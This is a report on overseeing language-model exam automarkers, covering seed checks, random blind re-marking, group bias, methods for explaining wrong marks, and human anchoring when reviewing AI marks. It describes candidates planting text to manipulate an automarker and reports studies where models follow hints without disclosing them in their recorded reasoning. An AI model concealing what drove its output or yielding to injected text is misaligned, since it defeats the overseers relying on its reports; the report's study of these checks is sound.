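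Yeadon and colleagues looked for school and textbook questions on which all five models gave zero and the human markers gave full marks. They found nine when the models had no solution to refer to. One question asked how much longer a soccer field is than an American football field. The textbook's answer was 9.4 yards, and the models gave zero for the more exact 9.361. They also gave zero for reasonable estimates and for correct explanations in unexpected words.

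Giving the models the correct solution raised the number of answers that all of them wrongly marked zero from nine to 12, possibly because it gave them a narrower template to match. Those 12 are about 2% of the 652 answers to which the human markers gave full marks. Checking one model's mark against another's would not have caught these errors, even though the models came from five different companies. In the psychology study, too, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were independent.

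A common proposal is to have people mark the answers about which the automarker is least confident. IELTS, an English test for people who want to study, work or settle abroad, recommends this in its advice on automarking, and Morley and Walland mention it as a possible safeguard. But it is difficult to find a measure of confidence that reflects accuracy. Corsi and colleagues had each model state its confidence in every mark and found these statements uninformative.

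Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, propose a measure that does not rely on the model's own account. They had OpenAI's o4-mini, now long superseded, mark 13,616 question parts from 296 students in Zurich. A statistical model estimates each student's ability (*θ*), and the difficulty (*b*) of each part. It also estimates how sharply the part separates strong students from weak ones (*a*). The share of the marks that a student should get is then

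expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The "risk" of accepting a mark is the difference between this expected share and the share the automarker gave. If *a* is 1.5, *b* is 0 and a strong student has an ability of 1, the expected share is 0.82. If the automarker gives this student 2 marks out of 8, a share of 0.25, the risk is 0.57. A board with a limit of 0.5 would send the answer to a person.

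For a weak student with an ability of −1, the expected share is 0.18. If this student writes an unusual but correct answer and the automarker gives it 2 out of 8, the risk is only 0.07, and the wrong mark stands because it looks normal for that student. The estimates of ability and difficulty at this stage also come from the automarker's own marks. If it is harsh on everyone's answers to one part, that part looks difficult, and if it is harsh on everything one student writes, the student looks weak.

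Cvengros and Kortemeyer also suggest having people mark whole types of question, such as those that need a drawing. In one answer, o4-mini misread the axis of an energy diagram as an electron and gave zero for a correct sketch. This rule is crude, but it does not depend on any sign that the program has made a mistake.

Sending some answers to people can also be unfair. Williamson points out that unless an item has an objectively right answer, people and programs will in practice apply slightly different criteria, so a candidate's mark may depend on which one marked the answer. The board would have to check that its rule does not send some groups' answers to people more often than others'. It would also have to check that the rule selects the answers that need a human marker, which requires examiners to mark some answers the rule did not select.

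### Groups of candidates

An automarker may give lower marks to candidates who write in a particular style, even when their answers are just as good. Corsi and colleagues warn that surface features of language vary with people's language background and education. If a model rewards complex sentences in a science exam, for example, students who are still learning English could lose marks for reasons unrelated to the science.

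Tests of older models give reasons for concern. Morley and Walland describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who gave five models the same content in Standard American English and in African American English. The models described the writers of African American English with negative stereotypes based on the dialect alone. GPT-4 did so even though it described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race. Williamson cites another 2024 study, in which Johnson and Zhang found that GPT-4o could predict an essay writer's race or ethnicity better than the essay's score. They also found that the gap between its marks and people's marks differed between groups, but could not determine which aspects of the essays were responsible.

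Boards remove names before marking, but dialect and style remain. Seeds rarely reveal whether these affect a group's marks, because too few seeds come from each group. If a group makes up 10% of candidates, a random set of 50 seeds will contain about five of its answers. If the signed errors have a standard deviation of 1 mark, the difference between the group's average error and everyone else's has a standard error of 0.47 marks, which is too large to detect a real difference of 0.3 marks.

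A board can test for the problem directly by looking for differential rater functioning, in which a marker treats one group more harshly than another for work of the same quality. The board has to compare the automarker's marks with examiners' marks on the same answers, because a difference in average marks may arise simply because one group wrote better answers.

Comparing each group's average error can still mislead. Suppose an automarker gives every weak answer one mark too many and every strong answer one mark too few, whoever wrote it. If 60% of one group's answers are weak and 40% of another's are, the first group's average error is +0.2 marks and the second's is −0.2. The automarker appears to favour the first group, although it treats equally good answers alike. The board should therefore compare candidates whose work is at the same level. Preferably, more than one examiner should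 judge that level, because a single mark is a noisy measure of quality.

With 1,000 random answers, 100 of them from the 10% group, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.11 marks, which is usually enough to detect a difference of 0.3. For a group that makes up 1% of candidates, the board would have to sample that group more heavily. Taking 500 answers at random from the group and 500 from everyone else gives a standard error of 0.06 marks.

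The comparison assumes that the examiners are not biased in the same way as the model. Morley and Walland review British studies of exam marking that mostly found no sign of bias related to candidates' sex. There is less evidence about language background, where an examiner and a model could both favour polished prose. The board also has to know which group each candidate belongs to, and may have to get that information from schools.

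### Answers written to influence the marker

Some candidates may try to raise their marks with text that affects the automarker but adds nothing to the answer. This is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the candidate's answer as text and does not always keep the two apart. Morley and Walland cite a study in which changes of this general kind reduced the accuracy of older automarkers by 10% to 22%. When they wrote in 2025, they knew of no tests of some forms of this problem on automarkers built from large language models.

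Good results on ordinary seeds are especially weak evidence that a model will mark manipulated answers correctly. Senior examiners choose seeds from real answers, and there may be no manipulated ones to choose from until students learn that a trick works. Williamson cites earlier guidance that students are very likely to change how they write once they know a program will mark their work. A seed record built up before students knew this would therefore be out of date.

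Other checks also have gaps. The automarker may not report low confidence in a mark that a candidate has manipulated, and candidates do not complain about marks that are too high. IELTS says test providers usually need a separate system to find unusual answers and pass them to examiners. A board can also have staff write test answers of this kind before launch, as long as it keeps them secret and reports the results separately from those on ordinary seeds.

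An examiner who marks the answer without seeing the automarker's mark should be much harder to influence in this way. If 1% of candidates used a trick, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about ten of their answers, and the automarker's marks on those would be unusually generous. If only 20 candidates out of 200,000 used it, the sample would probably contain none.

### Marking a random sample again

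Blind second marking of a random sample is the most general of these checks, because nobody has to guess in advance what might go wrong. The board randomly selects live answers, and examiners mark them without seeing the model's marks. If the two marks for an answer differ by more than the tolerance, a senior examiner marks it too, since the mistake may be the examiner's.

The sample has to be random for the result to describe live marking as a whole. Suppose examiners re-mark only the quarter of answers in which the program has least confidence and find that 12% of those marks are out of tolerance. If the rate among the other three-quarters is 2%, the overall rate is 4.5%. The examiners cannot calculate this from their results, because they have not re-marked the other three-quarters.

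The share of answers that people check is therefore a poor guide to how much a board or state knows about its automarker. In Texas, people review a quarter of the scores, but this review can measure the engine's accuracy only if the state picks enough of those answers at random. In New Jersey, people review flagged answers, which cannot show how often the unflagged scores are wrong.

Like seeding, random sampling can easily miss rare problems. If a problem affects one candidate in 10,000, the board would need to re-mark about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A sensible board would therefore split its examiners' time between random answers and answers that look unusual, and keep the two sets of results separate.

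### Prediction-powered inference

A board that has re-marked a small random sample can learn more from it by also using the automarker's marks on all the other answers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Survey researchers have long used similar calculations under other names.

Take the 8-mark item with 200,000 answers, and suppose examiners re-mark 400 of them at random. The simplest estimate of the automarker's average error is the mean signed error in the sample. But luck may have given the sample too many answers of one kind. Say the automarker gave 7 or 8 marks to 20% of all the live answers, but to 25% of those in the sample. If its average error is −0.7 on these answers and −0.2 on the rest, the plain average for the sample is −0.325. Weighting the two kinds by their shares of live marking gives a better estimate:

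(0.20 × −0.7) + (0.80 × −0.2) = −0.30

The board can now estimate the average mark that examiners would have given if they had marked everything:

estimated average examiner mark = average automarker mark on all live answers − estimated average signed error

If the automarker's average mark is 4.70, the estimate is 4.70 − (−0.30), or 5.00. If the signed errors have a standard deviation of 1 mark, the standard error is about 1 ÷ √400, or 0.05, and the 95% interval is roughly 4.90 to 5.10.

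The board could have ignored the automarker and averaged the examiners' 400 marks. If those marks have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be 0.10, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 1,600 re-marked answers. Using the automarker's marks therefore saves the examiners 1,200 markings, even though those marks are too harsh on average. The saving depends on how closely the automarker's marks follow the examiners'. If the automarker's errors varied more than the examiners' marks did, this formula would give a less precise estimate than averaging the examiners' marks alone. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to an unreliable program's marks.

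Hand-picked seeds cannot replace the random sample. Suppose the automarker marks ordinary answers correctly but gives 3 marks too few to unusual ones, which make up 5% of live answers. Its true average error is −0.15 marks. If the senior examiners choose only ordinary answers as seeds, the estimated error is zero. If they make 40% of the seeds unusual, to test the automarker thoroughly, the estimate is −1.2. More seeds chosen in the same way would shrink the standard error but would not bring either estimate closer to −0.15.

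A board could choose some of its seeds at random and have senior examiners agree definitive marks for them. Those seeds would be a valid sample of the answers available at the time, but not of scripts that arrived later. Senior examiners have time to agree marks for only a few scripts, so ordinary examiners will have to mark most of a large random sample.

Those examiners may share a bias of their own. If they are on average 0.2 marks harsher than the definitive standard, an automarker with a true average error of −0.30 will appear to have an error of only −0.10. The board can measure their bias by giving them seeds too.

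## Finding out why the automarker gave a wrong mark

Suppose an 8-mark biology item asks how plants make their food. The automarker gives 3 marks to a seed whose definitive mark is 6. Other senior examiners have looked at the answer afresh and agree with the 6. The overseer wants to know why the automarker gave a 3, mainly to find other candidates who lost marks for the same reason.

### Checks that need no view inside the model

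The overseer should first compare the scanned answer with the text that reached the model. If the handwriting software dropped a line, the model marked a different answer from the one the candidate wrote. To test whether this caused the wrong mark, the overseer types the answer correctly and submits it again. If it now gets 6, the transcription was probably at fault, and the other answers at risk are those the software misread.

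The model's output needs checking too, because a second program extracts the mark from it. If the model wrote that the answer made 3 of the 4 main points and deserved 6 marks, the program might have recorded 3 instead of 6.

If the input and output are in order, the overseer runs the seed several more times. Marks of 6, 6, 3, 6 and 6 would suggest ordinary variation between runs. Five more 3s would suggest that something in the answer or the instructions is causing the wrong mark.

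Suppose they are all 3s. The overseer then looks at other seeds with a definitive mark of 6. If the automarker gives most of them 3 or 4, it is harsh on work of this standard, and the cause may have nothing to do with this answer. If it marks most of them correctly, the overseer can look for something that this answer has and the others lack. The senior examiners' written reasons may help. In this case, they noted that the candidate also claimed, wrongly, that plants respire only at night. The question is not about respiration, and under the mark scheme examiners should ignore such remarks.

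Research on other subjects can suggest further causes to test. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a language model with teaching assistants who graded the same mathematical proofs. When two assistants disagreed, one had often missed a mistake. The model often identified the mistake correctly but took off more marks for it. It also marked proofs down for skipping steps the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only a third of the time.

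### Changing one feature at a time

The overseer can test a suspected cause by editing the seed and having the automarker mark the new version. The edit must not change the mark that the answer deserves, so a senior examiner should check each version. The automarker should also mark each version several times, in case the mark changes by chance. The results might look like this:

| Version of the answer | Usual mark | What the result supports |
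|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | |
| Spelling corrected | 3 | Spelling alone does not explain the low mark |
| Repeated sentence removed | 3 | This extra length alone does not explain it |
| "Sugar" changed to "glucose" (the scheme accepts both) | 3 | The automarker was not simply looking for the word "glucose" |
| Remark about respiration moved from the end to the beginning | 4 | The order has some effect on this answer |
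| Remark about respiration deleted | 6 | The remark matters for this answer |

Editing one feature at a time can miss a cause that involves two. Suppose the automarker takes 3 marks off any answer that has either poor spelling or a false remark. If this seed has both, correcting only one leaves the mark at 3, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. If no single edit works, the overseer should try pairs of edits. Five features give ten pairs, which is still manageable.

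The edits should also resemble what candidates write. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tests a scoring system built on GPT-5 models by adding meaningless text to answers and varying their spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure. The researchers generated the spelling errors at random, without the patterns of human writing, and describe this as a worst case. Random errors are useful for testing how much damage a system can withstand, but to explain the mark on a real answer, the overseer should use misspellings that candidates make.

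### From one seed to other answers

The mark rose to 6 without the remark about respiration, but this does not show which other answers have the same problem. The automarker might take marks off for any false statement, for any mention of respiration, or for anything irrelevant. To tell these apart, the overseer can replace the remark with a true sentence about respiration, then with a false sentence about something else.

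The overseer can also insert the original remark into seeds that the automarker marked correctly. If their marks usually fall, the remark has the same effect in other answers. If they don't, something else in the failed seed may have combined with the remark to lower its mark.

The last step is to test answers in which candidates made such remarks themselves. Suppose the senior examiners supply 60 more marked answers, 12 with a false but irrelevant remark and 48 without one. The automarker marks 9 of the 12 too low but only 3 of the 48, so the remarks seem to matter.

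But suppose only 4% of the 200,000 live answers, or 8,000, contain such a remark. At these rates, the automarker marked about 6,000 of them too low, along with about 12,000 of the other 192,000. The overseer has found a real fault, but it accounts for at most a third of the low marks. These estimates are rough because the samples are small.

### LIME and SHAP

Two widely used methods automate this kind of editing. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of an answer with different words or sentences missing, and has the automarker mark each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those marks as closely as possible. The formula predicts a copy's mark by adding up a contribution from each word or sentence. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting.

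SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the "members" are parts of the answer and the "winnings" are the mark. Let *n* be the number of parts, *S* any set of parts that leaves out part *i*, |*S*| the number of parts in that set, and *v*(*S*) the mark for an answer containing only those parts. The Shapley value of part *i* is

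φ(*i*) = sum over all such *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The formula gives the average change in the mark from adding part *i* to the answer, across every possible order of adding the parts.

Divide the biology seed into three parts: A names the raw materials, B explains the role of light, and C is the false remark about respiration. Suppose the automarker gives these marks:

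| Parts present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

C comes first in two of the six possible orders and changes nothing. It comes second after A in one order, which lowers the mark by 1, and second after B in another, which lowers it by 2. In the other two orders it comes last and lowers the mark by 3. Its Shapley value is therefore (0 + 0 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 3) ÷ 6, or −1.5. The same calculation gives 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and the three values add up to the mark of 3.

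The Shapley value of the remark is −1.5, yet deleting it from the full answer raises the mark by 3. Both figures are correct, but the effect on the full answer is more useful to the overseer, because SHAP averages over fragments that no candidate wrote. SHAP does better when two faults overlap. In the earlier example, where either poor spelling or a false remark is enough to lose 3 marks, treating the two corrections as the parts gives each a value of 1.5, even though neither correction alone raises the mark.

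But two corrections that each raised the mark by 1.5 on average, independently of each other, would have the same Shapley values. This illustrates Morley and Walland's objection that such scores do not show how the automarker assessed words in combination.

LIME and SHAP work by submitting altered answers to the model, so they need no access to its internals. Testing every combination of kept and removed parts requires eight versions of an answer with three parts, but more than a million versions of one with 20 sentences, so SHAP software normally tests only a sample. Marking 2,000 versions at half a cent each would cost about $10.

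Williamson cites Lottridge and colleagues, who judged in 2024 that importance scores of this kind could not yet explain AI-generated marks satisfactorily. She also warns that explanations produced by a separate model can mislead people about what caused an output. LIME's simple formula is such a model.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested explanations of ratings by deleting the sentences that the explanations identified. The texts were transcripts of elementary maths lessons, which observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. SHAP picked out the ten sentences that most affected the ratings from small fine-tuned models. Large language models also rated the transcripts, and each listed ten sentences as the most influential. On average, SHAP's list and a language model's list shared only one or two sentences.

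Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, meaning it better identifies what drives a rating. Part of their evidence is that deleting the sentences SHAP chose changed the small models' ratings more than deleting the sentences the language models chose. But the language models had chosen sentences to explain their own ratings, not the small models'. When each model was tested on the sentences chosen to explain its own ratings, the average fall per deletion was about 0.018 points for the small models, using SHAP, and 0.017 for the language models. The small models were also barely more accurate than giving every transcript the same rating. In SHAP's favour, deleting its top sentence often changed the language models' ratings too.

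### The automarker's written reasons

The overseer could ask the automarker to explain the 3. This requires no special access, and the reply is likely to sound sensible. It might give a limited account of how plants use light as the reason for the mark. Morley and Walland see no reason to believe such an explanation, because a model is trained to produce coherent text, whether or not it is true.

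The automarker's explanation can influence the mark only if it comes before the mark in the output, and even then it may leave out the deciding factor. Williamson cites a 2023 study of GPT-4 as a marker, in which Naismith and colleagues warn that its explanations may rationalise marks that depend on irrelevant features.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested language models that judged pairs of text summaries. The researchers changed only the labels on the summaries, for example by swapping the labels that identified which one came from a language model. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The models did much better when they first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting passages, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, which they could no longer change. A board could try the same procedure with a mark scheme,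 though results on summaries may not carry over to exam answers.

An explanation can be useful even if it is not an accurate account of how the model arrived at the mark. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models labelled extracts from classroom discussion and justified each label, and the wording of the justifications helped to predict which labels were wrong. An overseer could similarly use the automarker's explanations to find other answers worth checking. If the explanation for the biology seed mentions respiration, the overseer can search for that word in the explanations for all 200,000 answers and have examiners mark some of the matching answers. The examiners should also mark some answers without a match, because the automarker may have taken marks off for respiration without mentioning it.

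Comparing the automarker's explanation with an examiner's can also suggest where their readings of a script differ. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) measured how similar such explanations were to look for causes of inconsistent scores. But similar wording would not show that the examiner and the model reached their marks in the same way.

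### Recorded reasoning

Many models now generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the mark, so they look like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but they may leave out something that influenced the mark.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in 2025, reports a test of this. Researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer. In one version, the clue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. They kept only the cases in which the model gave a different answer without the clue and switched to the suggested one with it. They then counted how often the recorded reasoning presented the clue as a reason for the answer:

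disclosure rate = cases where the reasoning presented the clue as a reason ÷ cases where the answer switched to the clue's

The average was 30% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 19% on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. So in most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the clue affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 newer open-weight models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found a mention of the clue in about 87.5% of the recorded reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final written answers. An exam board that saves only the final answer may therefore discard the more informative text.

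*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a 2026 test of thirty models, including recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. All of them sometimes followed a wrong clue. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed the clues they followed, although the earlier GPT-5 had done so fairly often. Every model disclosed wrong clues more often than right ones, which is mildly encouraging because an overseer mostly investigates wrong marks.

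The measurements are uncertain because another language model judged whether the reasoning disclosed the clue. When an older and a newer version of Claude judged the same reasoning, the older one found much less disclosure. For many recent models, the researchers also saw only a summary of the reasoning, because the provider does not release the full text. A board would see only a summary too, unless it ran an open-weight model or its contract gave it access to the full text.

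*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a clue. A model might describe most of the steps it relied on and omit one influence. This is a fair objection to calling the whole record false. But if the omitted influence changed a 6 to a 3, the rest of the reasoning will not help the overseer find the other affected answers.

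A board could run the clue test on its own automarker. For example, it could add a note to some seeds stating that another examiner gave 3 marks, then check whether the mark moves towards 3 and whether the reasoning mentions the note. This would measure disclosure in marking rather than in multiple-choice questions, although the disclosure rate might differ for other influences.

### Looking inside the model

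Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal calculations. Morley and Walland describe one technique, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to separate the overlapping patterns in which the first stores concepts. Researchers can then try to identify those concepts. This work requires access to the model's parameters, a great deal of computing power and specialist staff, and it currently explains only part of what the model does.

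In principle, studying the automarker's internals could show the overseer why it gave a wrong mark. If researchers found an internal pattern that appeared whenever the automarker took marks off for an irrelevant remark, the board could check all 200,000 answers for that pattern. But the researchers would first have to show that the pattern affects the mark and doesn't merely accompany it.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found that this gap can be large. They studied 25 small open-weight models and 75 answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. They could predict human scores fairly well on emails and essays, but less well on very short answers, using only the numbers that a model computed internally as it processed an answer.

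They then had a language model damage good answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. They compared the internal numbers for the original and damaged versions and found a typical difference, or "direction", for each criterion. These directions were partly distinct on the emails and essays, so the models seemed to represent some of the criteria separately.

Finally, they added a direction to a model's calculations as it marked a damaged answer. If the model used each criterion separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction would. On average, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, about 2% of the total effect. Finding a "grammar" pattern inside a model does not show that the model applies the grammar criterion when marking.

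These models had not been trained to follow instructions, and most agreed only modestly with the human scores. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, so larger automarkers may behave differently. Huang and colleagues also note that human examiners can let an overall impression affect their marks on separate criteria.

### Whether examiners are any less opaque

Morley and Walland give several reasons for trusting examiners' explanations more than a model's. Examiners write annotations that show where an answer meets the criteria, and they can explain a mark to a team leader. They have also trained together, share a way of working and are accountable to other people for their marks.

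There is evidence that people know less about their own decisions than this suggests. Williamson accepts that nobody can give a complete and faithful account of the mental processes behind a decision. Some psychologists think that even careful marking consists of many rapid judgements, and that the marker reports only the combined result. In a 2022 study that Morley and Walland discuss, Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people project their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms, and so overrate how well they understand other people. Morley and Walland reply that people may still understand each other better than they understand a language model.

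The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold AI to a double standard by demanding explanations that people could not give of their own decisions. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure responds that this comparison leaves out the institutions in which people make important decisions. Courts and public bodies, for example, require reasons that others can examine and challenge.

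Maclure's point is strong when a candidate challenges a mark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, similarly requires a grading method to apply a stated standard and justify its result. But a senior examiner can use the mark scheme to justify the 6 on the biology seed without knowing why the automarker gave a 3. This justification would satisfy the candidate who wrote the seed but wouldn't identify other candidates who lost marks.

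Suppose a human examiner had given the seed script a mark of 3 and told the team leader it was because of the false remark about respiration. Training and accountability give the examiner good reason to be honest, but an honest explanation can still be mistaken. Shared practice is more useful, because the team leader may have seen other examiners make the same mistake and know which answers it tends to affect. Bonezzi and colleagues' finding is a reason not to accept the explanation just because it sounds familiar. The team leader should check the other answers mentioning respiration that the examiner has marked.

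The overseer can test an automarker's explanation in the same way as an examiner's, by checking whether it predicts which other answers have the wrong mark. There is still a reason to demand more evidence about the automarker. If an examiner's explanation turns out to be useless, the board can re-mark all 500 answers that the examiner marked, but re-marking the automarker's 200,000 is much harder.

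An automarker is also easier to experiment on than an examiner, who would soon notice 30 slightly different versions of the biology seed. If the automarker keeps no memory between requests, the overseer can measure how each change affects the mark without trusting any explanation.

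## How well examiners check an automarker's marks

An overseer who follows up a failed seed reads live answers with the automarker's marks beside them and decides which marks are wrong. People doing this kind of work tend to agree too readily with the marks they see. Ofqual noted in 2018 that team leaders who review an examiner's marks are more likely to agree with those marks, and it considered seeds more objective. Senior examiners settle a seed's definitive mark without knowing what the marker will give, so the marker's mark cannot influence theirs. Blind double marking has the same advantage.

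Seeds can therefore alert the overseer to a problem without this bias, but they do nothing to protect the checking that comes afterwards.

### Why people approve wrong marks

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number one has already seen. An examiner who would have given an answer 6 marks might give it 5 after seeing the automarker's 3. In Vidal Rodeiro's study of GCSE English, second examiners' marks were much closer to the first examiners' when they could see the first marks, although the comments on the scripts may have given some of them good reasons to change their minds.

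Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to follow an automated system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Wrong marks may also be rare. If 1% of marks are out of tolerance and each answer takes three minutes to check, an overseer sees a wrong mark about once every five hours. An overseer who approved every mark without reading the answers would be right 99% of the time, so overseers get little feedback that would distinguish careful reading from not reading at all.

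### Experiments on people who check AI output

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise, a list of which parts were correct, and a plainly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of its five parts correct, which deserved 8, and the others saw one with a single correct part, which deserved 2. The researchers had chosen the 5 themselves, but they told some teachers, selected at random, that a colleague had given it and told the rest that an AI grader had. Each teacher then gave the exercise a mark.

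| The 5 out of 10 was | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh marking error uncorrected when they thought the mark came from AI than when they thought it came from a human. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 marks as a share of the error left under the human label. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 marks, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

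The errors that remained under both labels are more worrying for an exam board. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks out. The average teacher was still 1.4 to 1.9 marks out, even with a list of the correct parts on the screen. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. The experiment had no group who marked the work without seeing a mark first, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment scheduled for autumn 2025, includes such a group. Its teachers see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short rationale.

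Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief in the AI grader's ability. This explanation is shaky, because they asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, and because the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague in both situations.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes to AI mattered here too, with people who were sceptical of AI catching more errors than those who favoured automation. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures than those who could just reject them.

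Marking software can easily create the same incentive. If approving a mark takes one click and changing it means writing a justification, the overseer has a reason to approve. A board could remove the difference by requiring a short reason either way, although this would slow the work down.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a check has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which it completed with hidden defects. People who missed defects often felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

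These catch rates may not apply to examiners, who have a mark scheme and training in how to use it. But examiners also work for longer than the Greek teachers, each of whom checked a single mark, and the errors they have to catch are less obvious. Warning examiners that the AI can make mistakes may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, though the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated.

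### Four ways to combine examiners and a program

Williamson compares several arrangements that require very different amounts of examiner time. The table below applies four of them to an item with 200,000 answers, assuming an examiner needs three minutes to mark an answer properly.

| Arrangement | Examiners' time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program marks everything, examiners check a sample of 1,000 | 50 hours | Nobody checks the other 199,000 marks |
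| Program marks everything, examiners review every mark | 10,000 hours | Saves no time if done properly, and invites anchoring |
| Examiner and program mark independently, a senior examiner reviews the 10% with large differences | 11,000 hours | Costs more than ordinary marking, and misses errors that both make |
| Program marks most answers and passes 5% to examiners | 500 hours | Errors that the program does not flag go uncorrected |

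Reviewing every mark may be the least efficient use of examiners' time, even though it seems the safest arrangement. It takes as long as marking without a program, unless examiners skim. If they skim and catch only 30% of the bad marks, 7,000 out of every 10,000 bad marks remain, each now with an examiner's approval. A second reviewer who also sees the automarker's mark adds less protection than it seems to. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between two checkers can overstate quality when the same suggestion has influenced both.

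Independent marking avoids anchoring in the first two marks. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) similarly recommends using GPT models as second graders that flag inconsistent marks for review. However, seeing both marks can anchor the senior examiner. Goulas and colleagues' results suggest hiding which mark came from the program, and it would be better still if the senior examiner marked the answer before seeing either.

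Passing selected answers to examiners takes little work, but its benefit is easy to exaggerate. Yeadon and colleagues ranked physics answers by how much several models disagreed about them, then calculated how much of the models' error a person could remove by marking the most disputed ones first. The calculation assumes that the person marks all of those answers correctly. An examiner who sees the models' marks may make mistakes, and disputed answers are likely to be hard for people too.

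Checking a sample costs least, and the examiners can do it blind. But it corrects only the few bad marks in the sample. Williamson also mentions splitting the work by skill, for example by having a program mark spelling and an examiner mark the argument. The board would then have to make sure that the program and the examiner did not both reward the same quality.

### Trials and proposals

Jisc's pilot in British colleges and universities required a person to oversee any AI marking. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes two problems from the pilot. Staff could be influenced by the AI's feedback, and their checks could shrink to a glance before clicking "next". Jisc doesn't blame laziness for the cursory checks, since colleges adopted the tools to save work and staff who read every answer closely save very little.

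Jisc's preferred remedy is for teachers to read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback. They then give their notes to the AI, which writes a second draft. This protects the teacher's first impression, but the second draft is no longer independent of the teacher, so its agreement with the notes confirms nothing. Jisc gives no figures for how many errors the method catches. Tom Moule, who wrote the account, says in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit may be richer feedback rather than saved time. Richer feedback would be of little use to an exam board, which mainly needs the mark.

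Estonia's exam authority already uses blind double marking for the essay students write at the end of upper secondary school. Two experts mark each essay, and the student gets the average. If the two marks differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third reading in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024.

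The researchers tested five language models, all now well out of date, on 1,545 essays from trial exams, which two people had marked out of 27. The models' totals fell within the range of the human marks for 46% to 68% of the year 9 essays, and for 36% to 55% of the year 12 essays, which only two of the models marked. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within the human range. GPT-4.1 marked the year 12 essays an average of 4.68 points too high, and a stricter prompt only reduced this to 4.27.

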